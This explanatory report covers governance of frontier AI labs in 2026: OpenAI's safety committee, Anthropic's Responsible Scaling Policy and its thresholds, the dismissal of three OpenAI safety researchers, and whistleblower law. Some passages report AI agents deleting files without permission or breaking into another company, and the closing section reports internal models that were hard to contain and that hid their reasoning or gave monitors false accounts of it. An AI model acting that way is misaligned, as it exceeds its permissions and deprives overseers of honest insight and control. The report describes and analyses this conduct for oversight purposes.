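OpenAI's main answer in the agreement is that these directors owe a duty to the mission and must take annual training on it. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, added to critics' worries when he testified at the trial that the public benefit corporation is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and described the nonprofit as a "grantmaking organization". Taken literally, his remark leaves out the committee that can halt the company's models, but he was answering a question about research staff and may have been speaking loosely.

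On 9 September Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who used to work at OpenAI, joined the nonprofit's board and the SSC. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026), he estimated the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% within a year and 15% within three years, and stressed that these were rough personal estimates. He doesn't think the industry, including OpenAI, is on track to make that risk acceptable.

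Christiano's appointment gives the committee a member who can challenge the company's researchers on technical grounds and has said publicly that developers should slow down when necessary. It may also help OpenAI keep its promise, in clause 14, that at least one director besides Kolter would serve only on the nonprofit's board by late October 2026. Christiano mentioned the nonprofit's board in his statement but didn't make clear whether the job also includes a seat on the company's board.

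One expert can still be outvoted, and will see only the evidence that reaches the committee. Christiano wrote that the rest of the world should judge OpenAI by "externally verifiable behavior and results". For the SSC, that would mean publishing which models it delayed and why, including any that management had wanted to release.

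## Anthropic: who approves a risk decision and who can change the rules

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, leaves most decisions about releases to its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and its Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), the employee responsible for carrying out its safety framework. The board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), a body of trustees with no financial stake in Anthropic, usually learn of a decision after those two have made it. At OpenAI, by contrast, a committee of directors can halt a release that management wants.

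Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy and has published nine versions since September 2023, five of them between February and July 2026. Because the policy changes so often, the power to change it matters about as much as the power to make decisions under it. Version 3.4, in force since 8 July 2026, was still current when Anthropic updated its policy page on 2 December 2026.

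### From a draft to a decision

Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report on the models it has released and on some that it uses only internally. The report has to cover at least four dangers. Two concern chemical and biological weapons: AI could help people with basic training make known ones, or help well-funded teams develop new ones. The others are AI systems that sabotage the organisations relying on them, and AI that automates research so quickly that nobody can keep up with the results. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets out these steps:

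1. Staff experts assess the risks and draft the report. They estimate how much risk remains after safeguards and explain whether the benefits justify it.
2. Other staff look for weak methods, gaps in the analysis and missing evidence. Anthropic usually asks trusted outsiders for comments too.
3. The chief executive and the RSO read the draft and the criticism. They decide whether the assessment is adequate and what Anthropic may develop or deploy as a result.
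4. They promptly send their decision, the report and the internal criticism to the board and the LTBT.
5. Anthropic publishes the report and discloses where it has removed text. At least 200 employees receive the complete version.

Sending the internal criticism to the board is a good idea, because Anthropic's directors should then get the objections without having to ask, as one of OpenAI's directors had to for proof of an approval. At the company with the file-deleting agent, the directors would receive the safety lead's objection in full, but possibly not until the day after the release.

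Anthropic can release several models between two Risk Reports, so not every release requires a new report. If a model is significantly more capable than any whose risks Anthropic has already analysed in public, the company must publish a separate analysis when it releases the model. The policy lists no review steps for that analysis, so only the RSO's general duty to approve "relevant" development and deployment decisions applies.

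If Anthropic started using a powerful model internally between reports, it must also explain in the next report how it made that decision and whether the decision still seems reasonable given what staff have learned since. This is a sound rule for reopening decisions because it sets a schedule and requires Anthropic to consider new information. But the same two people who approve everything else also approve this explanation, and Staw's experiment suggests that they will judge their own earlier decisions leniently.

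### If the chief executive and the RSO disagree

Anthropic writes that the chief executive and the RSO "will make the ultimate determination", but doesn't explain what happens if they disagree. The most natural reading is that both must approve, so each has a veto. A hasty reader could also take it to mean that the more senior of the two prevails. The policy doesn't provide for a tie-breaker or for escalation to the board.

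The RSO's duties include interpreting the policy where its meaning is unclear. An RSO could therefore rule that the policy gives the RSO a veto, which might be correct but would create tension with the chief executive.

The policy also doesn't specify who appoints the RSO or who can dismiss one. Anthropic could borrow Meta's rule that independent directors must agree before the company removes a privacy compliance officer. The policy could also count a disagreement between the chief executive and the RSO as a refusal until the board has heard both sides.

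The current RSO is Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). A co-founder is harder to sideline than an ordinary compliance officer and probably understands the models better, but also has more to lose if the company falls behind. Besides approving decisions, the RSO proposes changes to the policy, checks major contracts against it, makes sure safety work has enough resources, and receives staff reports of possible violations.

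### When the case rests on competitors' risks

Suppose a rival's agent deletes files without permission in 3% of jobs, and the invented company's agent does so in 2%. The product lead could argue that hospitals will buy one or the other, so releasing the better agent would reduce the number of lost files. Anthropic calls this a marginal risk analysis because it compares a company's product with the risks that already exist. In an absolute assessment, only the agent's own 2% rate would count.

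Anthropic allows the argument, but if it plays "a major role" in a decision to go ahead, both the board and the LTBT must explicitly approve the Risk Report. This is the only case in which the trust can veto a risk decision. When Anthropic considers the risk from the industry's AI systems as a whole to be high and justifies going ahead partly by comparison with competitors, it must also document what it knows about their models and safeguards, how the comparison affected its conclusion, and what it has done to warn the public and press for regulation. Anthropic's rule restricts who may approve the decision, while OpenAI's rule on responding to a rival limits how far OpenAI may lower its safeguards.

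The policy doesn't name anyone to decide whether the comparison played a "major" role. Executives who want to avoid two more approvals could therefore rate the absolute risk as low and mention competitors only in passing.

They have had little reason to do so yet. Mowshowitz noted with approval in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the August 2026 report considered both absolute and marginal risk. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), two of the four risk ratings had risen since February, though neither was above "low", and automated research stayed at "low". Someone who believes most of the risks are low can justify going ahead without mentioning anyone else. The exception will be tested when an honest assessment rates absolute risk as high.

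### What the trust can block

| Decision | Who makes it | The LTBT's part |
|---|---|---|
| Approving an ordinary Risk Report | Chief executive and RSO | Receives it afterwards |
| Approving one that relies heavily on comparison with rivals | Board and LTBT must both approve | Veto |
| Choosing external reviewers | Anthropic, after consulting the board | Veto |
| Starting an external review | The policy requires one in some cases | Can demand one at any time |
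| Amending the policy | Board, on a proposal from the chief executive and RSO | Anthropic must consult it |

The trust gained its powers over external review and a right to regular briefings in version 3.2, in April 2026. Its power to approve reviewers is useful because the company could otherwise choose lenient ones. The trust had not asked for a review when the August report appeared, and Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, thought it should at least request one next time.

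The trust has the least power over amendments. The chief executive and the RSO propose a change, and the board consults the trust but can approve the change even if the trustees object. Anthropic publishes the new text, with a list of changes, no later than the day it takes effect.

The trust does have some influence over the board because it elects some of the directors, such as the pharmaceutical executive Vas Narasimhan. Trustees who disliked an amendment could hope that these directors would vote against it, or could choose different directors later.

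The founders limit even this influence. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) examines the prospectus that Anthropic filed in October before selling shares to the public. On Mowshowitz's reading, a special class of share lets the founders largely run the company indefinitely, and the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, which would take control only once enough founders had left. Amodei and McCandlish, who make the decisions under the policy and propose its amendments, are both founders and so belong to the group that can outvote the trustees.

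### Thresholds, safeguards and a pause

The first two versions of the policy gave executives less discretion. Their if-then commitments required Anthropic to have a matching set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level (ASL), in place if a model reached a certain capability, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that, in the first version, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. Version 2, from October 2024, kept the commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards.

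| | Versions 1 and 2 | Version 3 |
|---|---|---|
| What a threshold leads to | Required safeguards | Plans for Anthropic, and stronger recommendations for the whole industry |
| If the safeguards aren't ready | Pause | Weigh the risks and benefits, with a duty to delay in two narrow cases |
| Other companies' behaviour | Makes no difference | Affects what Anthropic commits to |
| Main published evidence | Reports on capabilities and safeguards | Risk Reports every three to six months |

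Under the old rule, an executive who wanted to release a dangerous model had to show that the model was below the threshold or that the safeguards worked, and could not justify the release by arguing that the benefits were large.

Anthropic's best example of the old rule at work is the activation of ASL-3, its safeguards against people with modest resources who want to make chemical or biological weapons. In October 2024, Anthropic published a non-binding description of its plans. Software would screen users' requests and the model's answers in real time, slower checks would look for misuse afterwards, and a response team would close loopholes. No one person could get lasting access to the model's weights, and fake weights would bait thieves. Anthropic activated the safeguards in May 2025.

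Anthropic (2026) says the rule led staff to treat this work as a condition of launching. When the company couldn't tell whether a model had passed a threshold, it applied the safeguards anyway.

But the episode didn't test the promise to pause. The safeguards were ready and, by Anthropic's account, affordable, so the company didn't have to hold back a finished model for months while a rival sold one. Anthropic also loosened the standard the same month it activated the safeguards. Version 2.2, which took effect on 14 May 2025, stopped requiring protection against sophisticated insiders. Anthropic reasoned that the main danger came from large numbers of users tricking the model, and that few employees were capable of stealing it. The reasoning is plausible, but Anthropic should expect questions about changing a standard just as it had to meet it.

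According to ai.rud.is, the August 2026 report disclosed an eleven-month gap in the screening software, and Anthropic raised its earlier risk rating for known chemical and biological weapons as a result. The procedure for approving safeguards had not caught the gap.

Some of the old requirements were too rigid. Version 1 required a full set of tests every three months. Anthropic admitted that it had finished one set three days late, and said it used the time to improve the tests. More seriously, it admitted that some tests had omitted basic techniques for getting the best performance out of a model, and a weak test can make a dangerous model look harmless. Version 2 extended the interval to six months. It also turned the threshold for a model's ability to copy itself and survive on its own into a "checkpoint", which would lead to more testing instead of automatically requiring stronger safeguards.

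### The argument over the February 2026 rewrite

Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026 and removed the general commitment to pause. Anthropic gave two main reasons.

Anthropic had found the thresholds far more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that they were safe, but the results didn't prove that they were dangerous. It supported a laboratory trial to find out more. The trial's results were still ambiguous, and such trials take so long that better models are available before they end.

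Anthropic also argued that one company can't solve the problem. If Anthropic stopped while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and it would lose its ability to do useful safety research. It added that some safeguards for more capable models might be impossible for a single company to implement. It cited the research institute RAND, which considers security against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible" and likely to need help from national security agencies.

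Uncertainty is the weaker reason for dropping the pause. It didn't stop Anthropic from applying the old rule in May 2025, when the company took the cautious option. Anthropic mostly complains that its own doubts made it hard to persuade other companies and governments to act. The case therefore depends on the argument about competitors.

That argument can be written as a short inequality. Let *m* be the risk that Anthropic's own models add, *L* the safety lost because a paused Anthropic has less influence and does less research, *q* the chance that its pause leads rivals or governments to act, and *G* the risk avoided if they do. Pausing alone makes the world safer when

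*m* + *qG* > *L*.

As an invented example, suppose Anthropic's models add 0.1 percentage points to the risk of a catastrophe, losing the company's influence would add 0.5, and joint action would remove 5. A pause would then be worthwhile if it had more than an 8% chance of leading to joint action.

Anthropic's position requires *q* to be small. In 2023 it hoped that reaching a threshold would prompt other companies and governments to act. It now reports that this mostly didn't happen, although OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks and some governments began to require them. A critic can answer that Anthropic announced thresholds and added safeguards but never took the strongest step, stopping work on a model because its safeguards weren't ready, so nobody knows how a rival or a government would have responded.

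Critics can also argue that Anthropic rewrote the commitment just as it was about to constrain the company, and that a company that does this will never break its own rule. On 10 February, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic judged that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research. It added that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgement than it liked.

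Anthropic replies that it changed the policy openly and before reaching the higher levels. It could have kept the old structure and defined the next safeguards loosely enough to meet them easily, but it thought this would betray the policy's purpose. This is a fair point, because openly weakening a policy is better than keeping a rule that looks strict but requires little. Outsiders can also learn more about Anthropic's thinking from the new Risk Reports. But the reports don't replace the pause, because Anthropic can describe a serious risk in one and still decide to go ahead.

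Outside reviewers can't force a change either. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, examined part of the first Risk Report, which put the risk of catastrophe from automated research at "very low". METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion, although METR did not dispute the conclusion itself. The policy doesn't require the chief executive and the RSO to withdraw an approval after a review like that.

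Version 3 still requires Anthropic to delay development and deployment in two cases, both involving a model that crosses the threshold for automated AI research. In the first, Anthropic has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. It must then delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained, or until it loses its lead. In the second, Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument. It must then delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs.

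The first case makes sense because a clear leader can stop without handing the lead to a careless competitor. The second keeps Anthropic from being the careless company. Neither duty applies when several companies are close together and at least one has doubtful safeguards, which will be the situation most of the time. Anthropic also concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether either duty applies. Version 3.1 clarified that Anthropic remained free to pause whenever it thought best, which a company can do without a policy.

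### Was AI doubling the pace of research?

The first serious test of Anthropic's new policy was a dispute over a number. Anthropic worries that AI will speed up AI research, producing better models that speed it up further, until dangerous capabilities appear faster than anyone can prepare for them. Its threshold for automated research is met if a model could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It is also met by a "dramatic acceleration", meaning that progress is running, or Anthropic expects it to run, at twice its normal rate, plausibly in large part because of automation.

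Doubling the rate of progress fits two years' gains into one, which squares the yearly improvement because gains multiply. In Anthropic's example, computing power and efficiency each triple in a normal year, for a combined ninefold improvement. At double the rate, the improvement is 9² = 81-fold. If progress is *r* times as fast, the yearly improvement is 9 to the power *r*.

Anthropic had trouble settling on the definition. People could read the February wording as referring to researchers' productivity, and version 3.1 corrected that in April. In July, version 3.4 dealt with a harder case, in which AI tools make research much faster than it would otherwise be, but overall progress is flat because something else is slowing it down. Anthropic decided this would not meet the threshold, which it meant to mark the start of runaway improvement.

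That amendment took effect on 8 July, a week before the cutoff date for the August report's assessment of Anthropic's models. The new exclusion probably made little difference to the outcome, because the later evidence pointed to an overall rise in the pace of progress.

Anthropic wrote publicly in August that AI had sped up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". It was less certain in the private version of the report. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate there was just below two, and it thought this more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

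METR saw both the public and private versions. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models in use on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR thought the public version understated the acceleration and calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the private one. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic still leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed the threshold by then.

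In Anthropic's example, a factor of 1.97 turns a ninefold yearly increase into one of about 76-fold, while the threshold requires 81-fold. No existing measurement can distinguish 76-fold from 81-fold. Anthropic's sentence was therefore arithmetically defensible, but it was a misleading summary because a reader would not guess that the company's own staff considered the opposite plausible. The policy promises "direct, candid" reports. At least 200 employees receive the complete text, partly so that they can object if the public version hides something important, but this safeguard works only if someone compares the two versions and is willing to complain.

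METR's wider study covered the following months, and most of the study team concluded that by October Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The table compares the evidence with each part of the threshold's second route.

| What the threshold requires | Evidence by autumn 2026 |
|---|---|
| Double the rate expected without significant help from AI, and double the fastest sustained rate seen without it | About twice the earlier pace, though METR would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times |
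| Automation plausibly responsible for much of the doubling | METR credits AI with roughly 80% of the increase, a subjective estimate |
| Further acceleration likely if the trend continues | METR observed no bottleneck that would prevent it |

The first row is the least certain. On a composite of many benchmarks, METR's main estimate was 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a range from 1.5 to 2.8. In Anthropic's example, the low end of that range means a 27-fold increase in a year and the high end a 470-fold increase. A slow period before late 2025 could also make the later increase look larger than it was. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, but personal productivity is a poor measure of a whole company's pace.

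People at METR read the result differently. Ajeya Cotra, who works there, thought the threshold "has already been crossed", as quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). McCandlish wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the work. Outsiders can't easily judge between them. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic used its right to redact non-public information to remove most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

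### The November finding and what it required

In the first version of its prospectus, on 26 October, Anthropic warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. A week later it added that this had happened before. On 10 November it disclosed that it had "made a determination that we have met this threshold". It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. The quoted passages don't identify who made the determination.

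A day earlier, Anthropic had written that it did not believe its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". This is compatible with the later statement, which concerns a trend rather than a single model.

Relying on expectations is sensible here, because a safeguard that depends on test results will take effect only after research has already sped up. But outsiders then have to trust a forecast. Anthropic didn't tell investors which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when, and METR could not publish the forecasts it had seen.

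Meeting the threshold did not oblige Anthropic to pause. The policy lists what the company will do at this point:

- It will carry out ambitious research projects on security against the most capable attackers.
- It will keep central records of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for threats, including suspicious behaviour by employees and by AI systems.
- It will systematically assess how its models behave, and test whether its methods for doing so work.
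- Its own staff and software will become better at finding ways around its safeguards than all the participants in its programme of rewards for outsiders who find them.
- It will publish its progress on all of these in Risk Reports, with at least one independent outside reviewer.

Anthropic had started some of this before November. It launched the security projects by April, and *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company finished building its own system for finding loopholes on 6 October, ahead of its January 2027 target. That goal covered only the screening software for chemical and biological weapons. The policy sets no deadline for the rest. Target dates appear in a separate roadmap, and Anthropic describes its contents as public goals rather than hard commitments.

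The same part of the policy recommends much tougher measures for the whole industry, but Anthropic declines to commit to them alone. A company at this threshold should be able to argue strongly that not even hackers backed by a major state could use its models to cause a catastrophe, and that its chief executive could not get around its internal rules. Amodei had called on the industry in September to slow down, and Mowshowitz concluded from the prospectus that Anthropic would not slow down unless others did.

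Neither duty to delay clearly applied. One required clear evidence that no rival was close, and the other required strong evidence that every rival with a comparable model had its risks under control. Anthropic would have struggled to claim either, because in September OpenAI released a model it rated as Critical, two months after its agents broke into another company.

The policy's wording leaves it unclear whether Anthropic's duty to get a full external review has begun. The duty applies whenever a Risk Report covers a "highly capable" model and omits information that a reader needs to judge the risk. A model counts as highly capable if Anthropic concludes that the model itself crosses the threshold for automated AI research. In November the company reached that conclusion about its rate of progress, not about a particular model. As RSO, McCandlish interprets the policy and could decide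 that the duty hasn't begun. The measures listed above include a promise of outside review anyway, and the trust could remove the doubt by demanding a full review.

Anthropic could have acted on the threshold sooner, because meeting it now leads mainly to record-keeping, testing and publication. Under the *p* × *V* rule, a precaution that takes little effort is worth taking even when it is unlikely to be needed, and the private report had already said in August that it was plausible the factor exceeded two. Under the old policy, a similar finding could have stopped training until safeguards were ready, so executives would have had a strong reason to argue over the 1.97 figure. The less strict rule may have made it easier for Anthropic to admit in November that it had met the threshold.

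Anthropic told investors that it was still "evaluating the implications". Under its own schedule, the next Risk Report is due by mid-February 2027. Amodei and McCandlish can approve it without asking the board or the trust, unless the case for going ahead relies heavily on what competitors are doing.

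## OpenAI's dismissal of three researchers and the channels for dissent

Anthropic counts on the employees who receive a complete Risk Report to object if the public version hides something important. Employees will object only if they trust the company not to punish them. In October 2026, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had just dismissed warned that their former colleagues had become afraid to speak. OpenAI says it dismissed them for mishandling sensitive information, not for raising concerns.

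### What happened in October 2026

The three researchers are Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's investigation of the July break-in at Hugging Face. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to investigate independently. Wang was a programme manager on the safety team.

Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, and later news reports give this sequence:

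- 1 October: The Wall Street Journal reported the dismissals. OpenAI said the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures".
- 8 October: The researchers published a four-page letter to the SSC, the SAG and a third group, the Mission Advisory Council.
- 9 October: OpenAI wrote on X that they had broken clear policies, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).
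- By 31 October: Twenty Democrats in the US House of Representatives had asked Sam Altman to protect whistleblowers and to keep OpenAI's pause in place until independent oversight existed, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*.

OpenAI told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct with multiple violations, but it didn't disclose what they were. It also didn't link the dismissals to METR or to the Hugging Face investigation.

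The researchers were more specific. In their letter, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, and in posts on X, they gave these accounts:

- Korbak says OpenAI told him, in person and not in writing, that the reason was the way he had communicated with METR. He replied in public that "talking to METR was my job".
- Wang says OpenAI's reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. By her account, OpenAI had given her the access for recruiting, and the IT department failed to remove it when she asked. She later opened a sensitive email by accident and told the executive within minutes.
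- Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems' reasoning open to monitoring. He says that he discussed this work with board members and senior executives, checked with his managers, and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them.

The three also deny leaking to The Information, which published an article about Astra on 1 September. They say the article damaged their work.

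By these accounts, Korbak talked to METR, Wang opened an email that wasn't meant for her, and Balesni shared documents outside the company. They disagree with OpenAI about whether its rules allowed what they did. Korbak's reply doesn't settle this in his case, because an employee with permission to talk to an evaluator might still send it something confidential.

OpenAI says its policies are clear, while the researchers say the company was still developing them during the investigation. The SSC could check this by requesting the rules and messages and comparing their dates. No court or outside investigator appears to have ruled on the dispute.

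Balesni has also said he believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests. Neither the letter nor OpenAI's statements offer much evidence about the motive. Two earlier cases make some people suspicious. In 2024 OpenAI fired two safety researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, over alleged leaks, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*. In February 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had fired a senior safety executive who had opposed a plan to release AI erotica on ChatGPT. OpenAI said she had discriminated against a male colleague, an accusation she called "absolutely false", as quoted in KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week*. OpenAI gave a reason unrelated to dissent each time, and outsiders can't judge whether it was the real one.

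The way OpenAI handled the dismissals is easier to criticise. Korbak and colleagues mention a rumour that they had shared a memo meant for the board. They say nobody at OpenAI raised it with them, so they couldn't respond. In 2024 the law firm WilmerHale criticised OpenAI's old board for dismissing Altman without giving him a chance to respond. If the researchers are right, OpenAI's management repeated that mistake with people who had far less power than Altman to contest their dismissal.

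They also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to stop working with METR. Instead, OpenAI named METR in November as one of four organisations that would assess it from the inside. METR will still depend on employees to explain what it is looking at, and those employees may now be more careful about what they say.

### Reporting a breach and contesting a decision

An employee who objects to a decision may think the company broke a rule, or that it followed the rules and still chose badly. Companies design most of their formal channels for reports of broken rules.

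If the product lead at the company with the file-deleting agent had hidden the four deletions from the release committee, the safety lead could report a breach. But if the committee saw the deletions and approved the agent because 2% is below the company's limit of 3%, nobody would have broken a rule, and the safety lead would need a way to appeal the decision.

| Channel | If the company broke a rule | If the decision was allowed but seems wrong |
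|---|---|---|
| Manager | Can investigate or escalate | Can reconsider or escalate |
| Designated officer, such as Anthropic's RSO | Receives reports | Can reconsider, but may have made the decision |
| Anonymous report | The main purpose | Outside the scope at Anthropic, partly within it at OpenAI |
| Board member | Can order an inquiry | Can press for a reversal, but staff have no stated right to a hearing |
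| Outside evaluator | Can publish findings, within agreed limits | Can criticise the decision but not change it |
| Regulator | Can investigate and seek penalties | Can hear a warning of serious danger, but usually can't reverse the decision |

Managers are the only people in the table whom employees can approach about anything without special permission or a formal complaint. But they have often helped make the decision an employee objects to, or they report to the person who made it, and an objection that goes no further than a manager leaves no record.

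OpenAI's SSC is better placed than most bodies to hear an appeal, because it can halt a release without finding a breach. But an employee has to reach its members first, and OpenAI's safety framework gives staff no right to do so. Balesni's account suggests that some senior researchers could talk to directors informally, but a junior engineer might not know any directors.

### Anthropic's noncompliance policy

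Anthropic has a separate procedure for employees who suspect a breach of its Responsible Scaling Policy. According to Anthropic's current version of that policy, it works as follows:

1. An employee submits a report, either by name or anonymously.
2. The employee has a choice of recipients. One is the RSO, and at least one other must be an executive who doesn't report to the RSO.
3. If the report concerns the RSO's own conduct, at least one recipient must be a member of the board.
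4. Anthropic promptly investigates and records the report and its findings. If it confirms the breach, it takes "appropriate and proportional corrective action".
5. The board gets an update every quarter on all reports, including those that Anthropic didn't confirm. It hears promptly about any confirmed breach that involves a material safety risk. Anthropic may also tell the public, but doesn't have to.

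Anthropic promises protection from retaliation to people who make reports. Anonymous reports go through an outside service called NAVEX, according to AIWI, a group that supports whistleblowers in the AI industry. The service has a public link, so someone could use it from a personal device or after leaving the company.

The quarterly updates are useful because they include rejected complaints. If the RSO dismissed five reports about the same model, the directors would at least know there had been five. OpenAI's directors in 2022 had no such list and heard about a missed review by chance.

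But the policy doesn't name who investigates. The RSO both receives reports and interprets the policy, so the same person might judge whether the reported conduct was a breach. A report about the RSO must go to a director, but the policy doesn't explicitly remove the RSO from the investigation. It also has no matching rule for the chief executive, who shares the final decision on risk with the RSO. A report about the chief executive could go to an executive who works for them, and a director might not see it until the next quarterly update. Anthropic could fix this by applying the RSO rule to the chief executive too.

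The scope is also narrow. AIWI points out that this is explicitly not a complete whistleblowing policy. Anthropic handles other misconduct and breaches of law under separate policies, which it hadn't published when AIWI wrote its analysis. However, AIWI thinks outside research partners and organisations that test Anthropic's models can use the channel too.

The February 2026 rewrite of the Responsible Scaling Policy further narrowed the channel for dissent but did not close it. An employee could previously have reported the release of a dangerous model without adequate safeguards as a breach of the policy. In most cases, the chief executive and the RSO would now be entitled to approve such a release. An employee who disagrees can criticise the draft Risk Report, but the board and the LTBT receive that criticism only after the two executives have decided.

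### How OpenAI's policy compares

OpenAI published its Raising Concerns Policy in October 2024. Employees can report concerns to a manager, to legal or human resources staff, or to a hotline that accepts anonymous reports. The policy prohibits retaliation. It covers the whole company, whereas Anthropic's procedure covers a single document.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allows employees to use this channel to report suspected violations of the framework and to raise concerns about its implementation. The second use leaves some room for an appeal, because an engineer would not have to show that the SAG broke a rule and could argue, for example, that it had accepted weak safeguards. But OpenAI promises corrective action only when an investigation confirms a problem, and it is unclear how an investigation could confirm that a judgement was poor.

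Anthropic specifies more precisely which complaints reach its directors and when. OpenAI's broader channel would be more useful if an employee could ask the SSC to read an unresolved objection to a release and reply in writing. The SSC might get several requests before a major launch, but it could limit each employee to one and decline any that repeated an argument it had already answered.

The October dismissals show another limit of both policies. Each prohibits retaliation for raising a concern, but much of the disputed conduct was ordinary work with people outside the company. If an employee shares a document with an evaluator as part of an investigation, the employee and the company may both fail to see it as a report under the policy. The researchers therefore asked OpenAI to set out how staff may work with outside safety organisations. OpenAI should do this even if it was right about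 all three, because their former colleagues need to know what to avoid.

### From the 2024 exit agreements to SB 53

OpenAI used to restrict criticism much more directly. In May 2024 Kelsey Piper, then at Vox, reported that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign agreements never to disparage the company. Those who refused could lose shares they had already earned, and those who signed couldn't reveal that the agreement existed. Daniel Kokotajlo, the researcher who later spoke publicly about Microsoft's test in India, refused. Altman apologised and said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's earned shares. The company then released former employees from the restriction.

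In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter titled *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked AI companies to stop using agreements that bar criticism of the company over risk-related concerns, and to let employees raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation. They also asked companies to promise not to punish people who went public after other channels had failed.

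Kokotajlo later described a subtler pressure, which removing a clause from an exit agreement does not address. In a 2024 interview with Fortune, he said there was a "chilling effect" on colleagues who wanted to publish research on the risks of AGI, and that OpenAI's communications and lobbying staff had growing influence over what they could publish. Timnit Gebru had faced a similar problem at Google in 2020.

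Companies have since accepted part of what the letter asked for. Anthropic now promises not to impose non-disparagement terms that would discourage people from publicly raising safety concerns. Anyone who signs an agreement with a non-disparagement clause may disclose that the clause exists.

California made some of these protections compulsory with SB 53, a law on advanced AI that took effect in January 2026. Its whistleblower rules apply to employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not stop them from disclosing certain information, or punish them for doing so, if they have reasonable cause to believe one of two things:

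- that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk
- that the developer has broken the law's transparency rules

The law's provision on danger applies even without a breach. If a company follows its own framework but is about to release a model that could cause a catastrophe, a safety researcher can warn the state's attorney general and still be protected. This is the closest thing employees have to a protected way of contesting a lawful decision, although the attorney general can't simply overrule that decision.

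Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. They must update the person who made the report every month and inform officers and directors at least every quarter, excluding anyone the report accuses. Anthropic's policy doesn't explicitly state this exclusion.

An employee who sues has to show that a protected disclosure contributed to the punishment. The employer must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have punished the employee anyway for legitimate reasons. This standard is demanding for a company that relies on a vague charge such as a breach of trust.

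SB 53 might not help the three researchers much. They probably held the kind of job it covers, but it protects only disclosures to the attorney general, federal authorities, managers and colleagues with the power to investigate. That excludes disclosures to METR, rival laboratories and journalists. Korbak would have to show that OpenAI punished him for a warning he gave inside the company or to the authorities, not for what he told METR. The law also doesn't cover most engineers who don't work on safety. California's general whistleblower law protects those engineers if they report a suspected violation of law, but not if they only think a lawful release is dangerous.

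The European Union's rules are broader in some respects. From August 2026, the AI Act extends the EU's whistleblower directive to breaches of the Act. The directive covers contractors as well as employees, and it can protect someone who goes to the press, for instance if earlier reports led to no action or the public faces imminent danger. But the person must be reporting a breach of EU law, so the directive offers little to someone who only disagrees with a decision.

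### The November debate over unreleased models

Several weeks after the dismissals, employees were still arguing about safety. On 24 November, Mills (2026) described the debates inside both companies in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, citing more than two dozen people familiar with them, including some employees. Many employees no longer believed that the most powerful internal models could be released safely. According to these sources, the models had become difficult or impossible to contain in some internal tests, and the most advanced ones sometimes hid their reasoning or gave monitors a false account of it.

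According to the sources, some people think researchers can fix the problem, while others want to keep future frontier models inside the companies and sell only products built on them. A third group wants the companies to stop training new models entirely. Several employees also told Mills that executives no longer understood how severe the risks were, and some feared that the executives would put profits first.

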